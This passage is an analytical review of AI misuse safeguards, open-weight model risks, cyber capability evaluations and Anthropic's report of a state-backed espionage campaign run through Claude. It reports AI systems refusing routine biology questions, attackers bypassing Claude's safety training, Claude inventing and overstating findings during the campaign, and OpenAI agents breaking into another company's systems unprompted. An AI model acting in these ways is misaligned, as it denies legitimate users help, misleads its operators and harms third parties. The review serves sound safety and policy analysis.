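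Some requests would be worrying from a stranger but are routine from a vaccine laboratory. One response is to remove the relevant knowledge from the model, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) objects that this ignores context and so cannot settle dual-use cases by itself. Access control can settle them because the developer decides who may use which capabilities. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted organisations are an example, though they share the main weakness of managed access to biological tools, which is that checking users' credentials does not establish what they intend to do.

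### Why developers combine imperfect layers

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 of every 100 dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, the second catches nine of the ten requests the first missed, and one gets through. If both miss the same requests, all ten get through. If the second catches half of what the first missed, five get through.

The share of requests that get past two safeguards is the share the first misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. A developer cannot learn the second share by testing each safeguard separately. Multiplying the two average miss rates will often give too low an estimate, because a determined attacker looks for requests that defeat both safeguards.

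Some evidence suggests that developers can make safeguards fail more independently of one another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined an ordinary classifier, which reads the text of a conversation, with a "probe", which reads the calculations the model makes as it writes. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information, the scores from the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those from two text classifiers, and the combination stopped more attempts. The researchers chose the weight of each part using the same data on which they measured success, which somewhat inflates the result. But equal weights worked almost as well, so this probably matters little.

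Safeguards that stop most single attempts can also fail against someone who keeps trying. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent, that would imply a success rate of only about 7% per attempt (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). The figure comes from tests of attacks that hijack AI systems, not from requests for biological help, but the arithmetic applies to both. The risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to combine classifiers with monitoring that detects them.

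Extra layers of safeguards can also block more harmless requests. If either of two safeguards can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they could block almost 2%.

### How well classifiers work

Anthropic trains its classifiers using what it calls a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. If a new threat emerges, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new examples.

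Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first invited 405 people to attack a prototype by trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked reliably. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype refused too many requests for everyday use, and far more than later versions did.

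The researchers then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons information. In automated tests that included new kinds of attempt, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On Anthropic's live service, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 in every 10,000 requests. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

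The 14% figure is for attempts designed to defeat refusal training, and it shows how little protection the training gives against someone who knows how to get around it. A model would be much more likely to refuse a plainly worded request.

The human test was a search for methods that would work on nearly every question, because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. This is a sensible way to measure protection against novices, but it is less informative about trained people, who might need an answer to only one question and could use a less detailed answer.

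Testers have sometimes got past these safeguards, including some newer versions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared the earlier design with three successors, again by paying people to attack them. They counted a weakness as serious if attackers could use it to get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of live traffic refused |
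|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the system needs less computation. In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more computation. About one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

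The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier design in 695,000 queries, and one in the final design in 198,000. At the earlier rate, they would have found three or four in that many queries. If the final design were no more secure, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also inexact because the systems protected different models and the rewards for testers changed. The final design is probably more secure, but one discovery is too few to estimate by how much.

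Anthropic also states in its summary that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That compares the new system with the chemical weapons version from 2025. Against the earlier design in the table, the fall is only about a third, and two of the alternatives refused harmless requests less often than the final design. The 0.05% figure is more solid, because it comes from running the system in the background on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

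Anthropic made these measurements itself, although outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested versions of the system. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, which makes it hard to tell whether other companies' classifiers work as well as Anthropic's.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

An average over all users can hide a high refusal rate for a few of them. Suppose one request in 100 concerns biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of biology requests were refused. Cunningham and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

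*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's experience with these safeguards. Claude Opus once refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In September 2026, the researcher and a colleague asked several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the subject, rated the best of those answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5.

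This was one question with one grader, so it is weak evidence about which models are better at biology. But it illustrates a difficulty for developers. If a closed model refuses too much, legitimate researchers have a reason to switch to models whose developers cannot monitor their use, and the refusals do not prevent misuse if the same answer is available elsewhere.

### Why these layers do not bind open-weight models

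When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, their requests do not pass through the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or close. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer cannot recall the model or make users install a corrected version. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which would stop many casual users but not someone who already has a copy.

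*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes risk assessment. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. A developer can assess a closed model as people will use it, with its safeguards on, but should assess an open-weight model by the most that a skilled and well-funded group could get it to do. A level of ability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

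The largest open-weight models are expensive to run and modify, so at first only well-resourced groups can do much with them. This gives only limited protection, because one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall links the problem to the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Even if every American company protected its models perfectly, users could choose a capable model from elsewhere.

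### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Because the company would lose control of the models on release, it first tried to find out how dangerous others could make them.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions, which OpenAI did not release, did worse in tests than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public.

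OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results affected the release. OpenAI asked whether attackers could bring the larger model up to High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with training methods as good as OpenAI's own. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

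This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refused dangerous requests, because an attacker would modify the model. Few outsiders could have trained it more effectively than OpenAI at the time, but the weights will still be available as training methods improve.

gpt-oss was somewhat less capable than o3, but its margin of safety was also smaller than that comparison suggests. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution to the reasoning version of GPT-5, which was about as capable as o3 in biology.

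Comparing a new release with existing open models makes sense, because a model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available, but it can miss small increases that accumulate. If ten successive releases each increased the risk by 5%, the total risk would rise by 63%. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. Developers could guard against it by also comparing each release with a fixed past baseline.

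### Removing dangerous material from training data

The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to prevent them from learning dangerous material. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, tested this approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the material out before training. O'Brien, a co-author, explains that refusal training only suppresses dangerous knowledge, which remains in the weights for someone to recover.

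According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering training data can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harmful uses. Tse and colleagues cite several studies with similar findings and report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering may still make the model less useful for related work such as vaccine research, and the developer cannot turn it off for a trusted laboratory the way it could turn off a classifier.

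Filtering has other limits. It restricts what a model knows, but the model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. It seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The datasets are also huge and multilingual, and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments with training data are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

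*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) works better than removing whole documents. This could preserve more of the harmless science in a paper with a few dangerous passages.

Developers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups it with data filtering as a way of limiting what a model can do. Unlearning has so far been much less dependable than filtering, because many methods hide the knowledge without removing it.

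It is unclear how many companies filter the training data for their open-weight models. O'Brien had seen little information from developers about this. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Safeguards on closed models can delay wider access to a dangerous ability only until open models catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are less than a year behind. More recent estimates of the gap are shorter, although they depend on what researchers measure.

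*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

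Using a different index, Epoch AI found in May that the gap had averaged four months since the start of 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months there, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

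None of these estimates measures biological ability, which may lag by more or less, but general scores give a rough idea of how quickly the abilities that worried companies in 2025 spread. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, with overlapping margins of error. People could therefore download a model of similar general ability about eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5 with its High safeguards.

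That may not have mattered much in practice, since the leading models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to beginners' laboratory work in the Active Site trial. The present situation is harder to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, and Anthropic thinks its recent models may give significant help to people who want to cause harm. No published laboratory trial has tested models this capable.

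### The benefits of open weights and the choices that remain

Open-weight models have large benefits that closed ones cannot easily match. Groups that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt an open-weight one to their needs, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on their phones without a signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology, but these uses are concrete, and neither is obviously dangerous.

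Openness also helps safety research. It lets outsiders check a developer's claims and study a model's internal calculations, which a chat interface does not reveal. Researchers need models they can modify to study safeguards that survive modification.

Most open-weight models are not capable enough to justify giving up these benefits. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models near the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for less capable models. According to Mozilla, the United States debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

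Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives people time to find problems before the weights are public. Publishing the weights is still just as hard to reverse, so a staged release is useful only if the company is willing to withhold them.

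Once a model is public, the remaining protections lie outside it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends that society-wide measures complement technical safeguards. DNA order screening is one such measure.

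## Competitions and tests in finding software flaws

The best-known cyber finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* merges results from two competitions. In their summary of the cyber findings, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in "one premier cyber competition" and so ranked in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. Seven AI systems together achieved the 77% in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. No human teams competed in the final. The top 5% ranking comes from a contest held five months earlier, in which AI agents and people solved the same security puzzles.

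The error makes the AI agents of 2025 look more capable than the evidence supports. It matters less now because the best models of late 2026 can do much harder tasks than either contest required.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, aimed to develop systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, the publicly available code on which much critical infrastructure depends. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal and seven reached the final, where their systems had to work without human help. The systems combined language models with conventional security tools, so their results do not show what a language model could have done alone.

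Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the competition's database and the finalists' code. The final lasted about 143 hours. Its scored tasks used 24 real programs, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

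A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it, since a repair is worth more to the software's maintainers. It could earn further points by judging whether bug reports were valid and by linking each flaw to its repair. Later answers earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones reduced the score.

| Team | Points for proving flaws | Points for repairs | Total, including other points |
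|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

These scores partly measure reliability. Team Atlanta gained most of its lead after the second- and third-place systems stopped working. Lacrosse's system proved the same flaw more than 1,200 times before it ran out of computing resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues found that a system reliably applying standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Almost half of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta, but their explanation of its victory does not flatter the team.

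Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. Under ideal conditions, an established automated testing method found 34 of the 63 without a language model. The finalists found 22 that this method missed, which is the competition's best evidence that language models helped. For 15 of those 22, however, the task directed the system to a recent change in the code, so it had much less code to search.

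Repairs were harder to get right. Some stop a program from crashing but leave the underlying flaw in place, or change what the program does. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI systems on the same flaws, human reviewers rejected 38% of one system's repairs and 46% of the other's, although all had passed automatic checks. About 84% of Team Atlanta's repairs in the final were correct. For two other finalists, the share was less than a third, mainly because they submitted bursts of invalid repairs on one or two tasks.

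The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten programs. Finding these flaws is stronger evidence of practical value than finding planted ones, because they had remained in software people were already using.

### Where the 77% comes from

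DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws. Together, the finalists found 54 of them, or 77%, the figure that Cybersecurity Dive and Axios reported. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the share found to 86%. The finalists repaired 43 flaws, or 68% of the 63.

A flaw counts towards the 54 if any of the seven systems found it, and DARPA does not credit any one team with all 54. The combined total is at least as high as the best single system's score, and it is usually higher. For example, if two systems each find 40 flaws and 30 of these are the same, their combined total is 50.

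Bengio and colleagues make the same mistake in the main text, where they attribute the 77% to "one AI system". In fact, seven AI systems together found 86% of the planted flaws. That is a better result for AI as a whole, and both defenders and attackers can use several systems at once, but it shows less about what any one system could do.

### The contest behind the "top 5%"

The ranking matches a contest called AI vs. Humans, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran it with the company Hack The Box in March 2025. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which contestants must find and exploit a weakness in each puzzle to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

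The best AI agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams, just inside the top 5%. But only 158 teams solved any of the 20 puzzles, and 20th place among those is in the top 13%. The top 13% figure is probably the better guide to how the agent compared with active competitors, because teams that solved none may barely have tried.

The contest also suited the agents. It had only two kinds of puzzle, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code, and contestants could solve every puzzle on their own computers. Petrov and Volkov, who specialised in testing these systems, had chosen the puzzles expecting AI to solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20.

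Agents did worse later that month in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with more varied puzzles. The best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th, roughly in the top 10% of the 8,129 registered teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one puzzle. About two thirds of the puzzles required contestants to interact with other machines, which some of the agents were not designed to do. From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI had an even chance of solving a puzzle that took a typical human participant an hour.

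### From a school contest to a professional one

Bengio and colleagues give a starker example of how the choice of contest can make an AI system look much more capable than it is. One system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, which is aimed at high school students, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional-level contest.

The PlaidCTF result was already becoming weaker evidence of AI's limits when the report appeared. In November 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 came 25th in one of that year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. It finished one place behind the team ranked third in the world and one place ahead of the team ranked seventh. This was a different model in a different contest, so it does not contradict the PlaidCTF result, but it does show that some AI could by then solve professional-level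 puzzles.

### What the four benchmarks measure

Bengio and colleagues also chart the best AI scores over time on four benchmarks. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. HonestCyberEval tests whether a model can exploit software automatically. CyberSOCEval, which is closer to a defender's work, tests whether a model can interpret records of how malicious software behaved.

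CyberGym gives a model a description of what to look for, so a rising score does not show that the model is getting better at finding unknown flaws. Discovery is harder to benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found no public benchmark that measured the discovery of flaws in source code and still had room for the best models to improve.

By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had come close to the highest achievable score on two of the report's four benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. That maximum can be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague for a model to know which flaw it should trigger. Once several models reach the maximum, a benchmark can no longer measure the differences between them.

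### Why scores can overstate or understate the risk

Knowing that a puzzle has a solution gives contestants an important advantage over real attackers, who may spend weeks on a system that has no flaw worth finding. Many tests also give the model a program's source code, and Bengio and colleagues note that success under those conditions does not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. Real networks may also have staff and software watching for intruders, whereas a model in a test usually faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

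Other features of tests make models look weaker than they are. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions that testers give it. On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40% to 92% after another group spent five weeks improving the setup without changing the model, according to Petrov and Volkov.

Testers also limit how much a model can write and compute before they stop it. Most older models gained little from a higher limit because they soon got stuck. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this began to change in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher.

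These errors concern different situations, so they do not cancel out, and a single score cannot measure the danger in both. A test without defenders may greatly overstate the danger to a closely monitored bank, while a test with a small budget may understate what a well-funded attacker could do to a neglected company network.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence on two skills that an attacker needs, finding flaws and exploiting known ones.

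The evidence on exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

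On Irregular's benchmark of complete, multi-stage tasks, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its runs and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, finished 36.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had finished none.

It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a much larger search would probably have found more flaws even with an older model.

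Results from curl, a heavily checked open-source program, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools already, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. But this was a single program, and it had been examined unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

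Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages could still make a large practical difference. For example, if a person needs an hour to check each reported flaw, a tool that is right 90% of the time yields 90 real flaws per 100 hours of checking, while one that is right 30% of the time yields 30.

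### Attacks on simulated networks

According to the 2026 report, AI agents could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must complete a whole sequence of steps. The first range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

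In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025.

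A success rate of 3 in 10 is more worrying when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, five attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). On a real network, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

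AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

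AISI could not tell whether those two models marked a lasting acceleration. Its test set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a tight budget, so the test was too easy to measure the limits of the model's ability.

AISI therefore built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. This removes one of the main reasons to think that such tests overstate what AI can do.

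AI can now carry out a long attack by itself, at least under test conditions. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. The target was also a simulated company, so the result may not carry over to a real one.

Less restricted models are also improving. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulations with stronger security measures. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

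### Weaknesses in cryptography

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not, for example, break encryption, because it lacked the precise numerical reasoning required. Events in 2026 made this claim outdated in two stages.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results its researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

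The two results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours whether it works. The AES result is a subtler speed improvement that takes more expert attention to check. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if people have stated the theorem correctly.

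The second stage came in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been testing unreleased models, and each company, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. They disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming mistake would not remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public and say they do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

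The statement followed several days of confusion. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it issued a notice with two other federal bodies that found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets. Both assessments could be right if the attacks are not yet practical on a large scale but could become so while some of today's secrets still matter.

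The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, which makes sense while so many systems remain exposed. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how severe the weaknesses are or how much of the work the models did themselves. A weakness also does not necessarily let anyone read encrypted messages. Still, two companies made such discoveries independently, and the US government considered them serious enough to call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

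## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

The most automated real-world cyberattack that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an espionage campaign in which, by Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps. The report's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is now out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

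### Targets, detection and response

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins, although CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for blaming China. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

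Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers had bypassed Claude's training against harmful behaviour, but they continued long enough for Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

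This ended the group's use of those accounts, but the spying may have continued. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their ongoing access to some networks to other teams.

### What the 80–90% measures

The attackers built a system that divided each operation into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies studied the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. The system also recorded its progress, so it could resume an operation days later without a person having to reconstruct what had happened.

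People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full account, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

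Anthropic inferred the split between human and AI work from the volume, speed and pattern of requests to Claude. At their peak, the requests came several times a second, too fast for someone typing instructions. This is good evidence that software was running the operation, but only a rough guide to the human share, because Anthropic could not see any work the attackers did without Claude.

The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Anthropic applies it to "tactical" work, meaning carrying out the operation, in its full account, but to the whole campaign in its summary. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the effort involved in an intrusion. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that building the system was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour, according to Lawfare.

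Suppose the tactical work took 100 hours, of which AI did 85, and people had spent another 100 hours building the system. AI's share of the total would be about 43%. But the group would need to build the system only once, so AI's share would rise with each later campaign.

Klein thought that one person using the finished system could do the work of about ten. This matches the top of Anthropic's range, since someone who does only 10% of the work can in principle run ten operations in the time one used to take. If AI did 80%, the gain would be fivefold. Claude's share includes hours it spent on useless work, so neither figure measures success.

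### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved by using Claude. Just Security notes that some outside researchers cited these errors as a reason to doubt that the campaign was effective.

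According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, security researchers including Kevin Beaumont also complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders check whether an attacker has been in their networks. The article quotes Daniel Card calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else could.

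The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the campaign that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun was not a neutral observer either.

The lack of technical evidence is the most serious of these objections. Without that evidence, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were, how many organisations they breached and how much of the work AI did. The marketing objection is weaker because, although the announcement advertised what Claude could do, it also revealed that spies had used Claude against real targets and that Claude had invented some of its results.

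Anthropic agreed with part of the criticism, telling CyberScoop that effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled people. It had also shared information privately with authorities and industry partners.

Anthropic's next major threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), included indicators of compromise for several newer cases. Microsoft had already independently described part of one of those operations. This makes Anthropic's claims about those cases easier to check, but it does not fill the gap in the evidence about the 2025 campaign.

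In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray argues that defenders should prepare for AI-enabled attacks whatever the truth about this one, because it would be foolish to assume that AI hacking won't improve, even if it was unimpressive in 2025.

### The claim that no attack had been fully autonomous

The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributed the lack of fully autonomous attacks to AI agents losing track of where they were in long operations and failing to recover from simple errors.

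Even a low error rate matters in a long operation. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes has about a 36% chance of completing 50 steps (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it could repair three quarters of its mistakes, its chance would rise to about 78% (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). An agent that learns to recover from errors therefore becomes much more dangerous, even if it makes just as many.

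The espionage campaign only partly supports this explanation. Claude invented results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the people in the campaign mainly approved decisions, and a spy agency might want to keep control of those even if its AI were perfectly reliable, since a careless attack could expose the operation. So their involvement does not show that Claude would have failed without them.

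Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of full AI autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because AI already lets people with less expertise carry out more attacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

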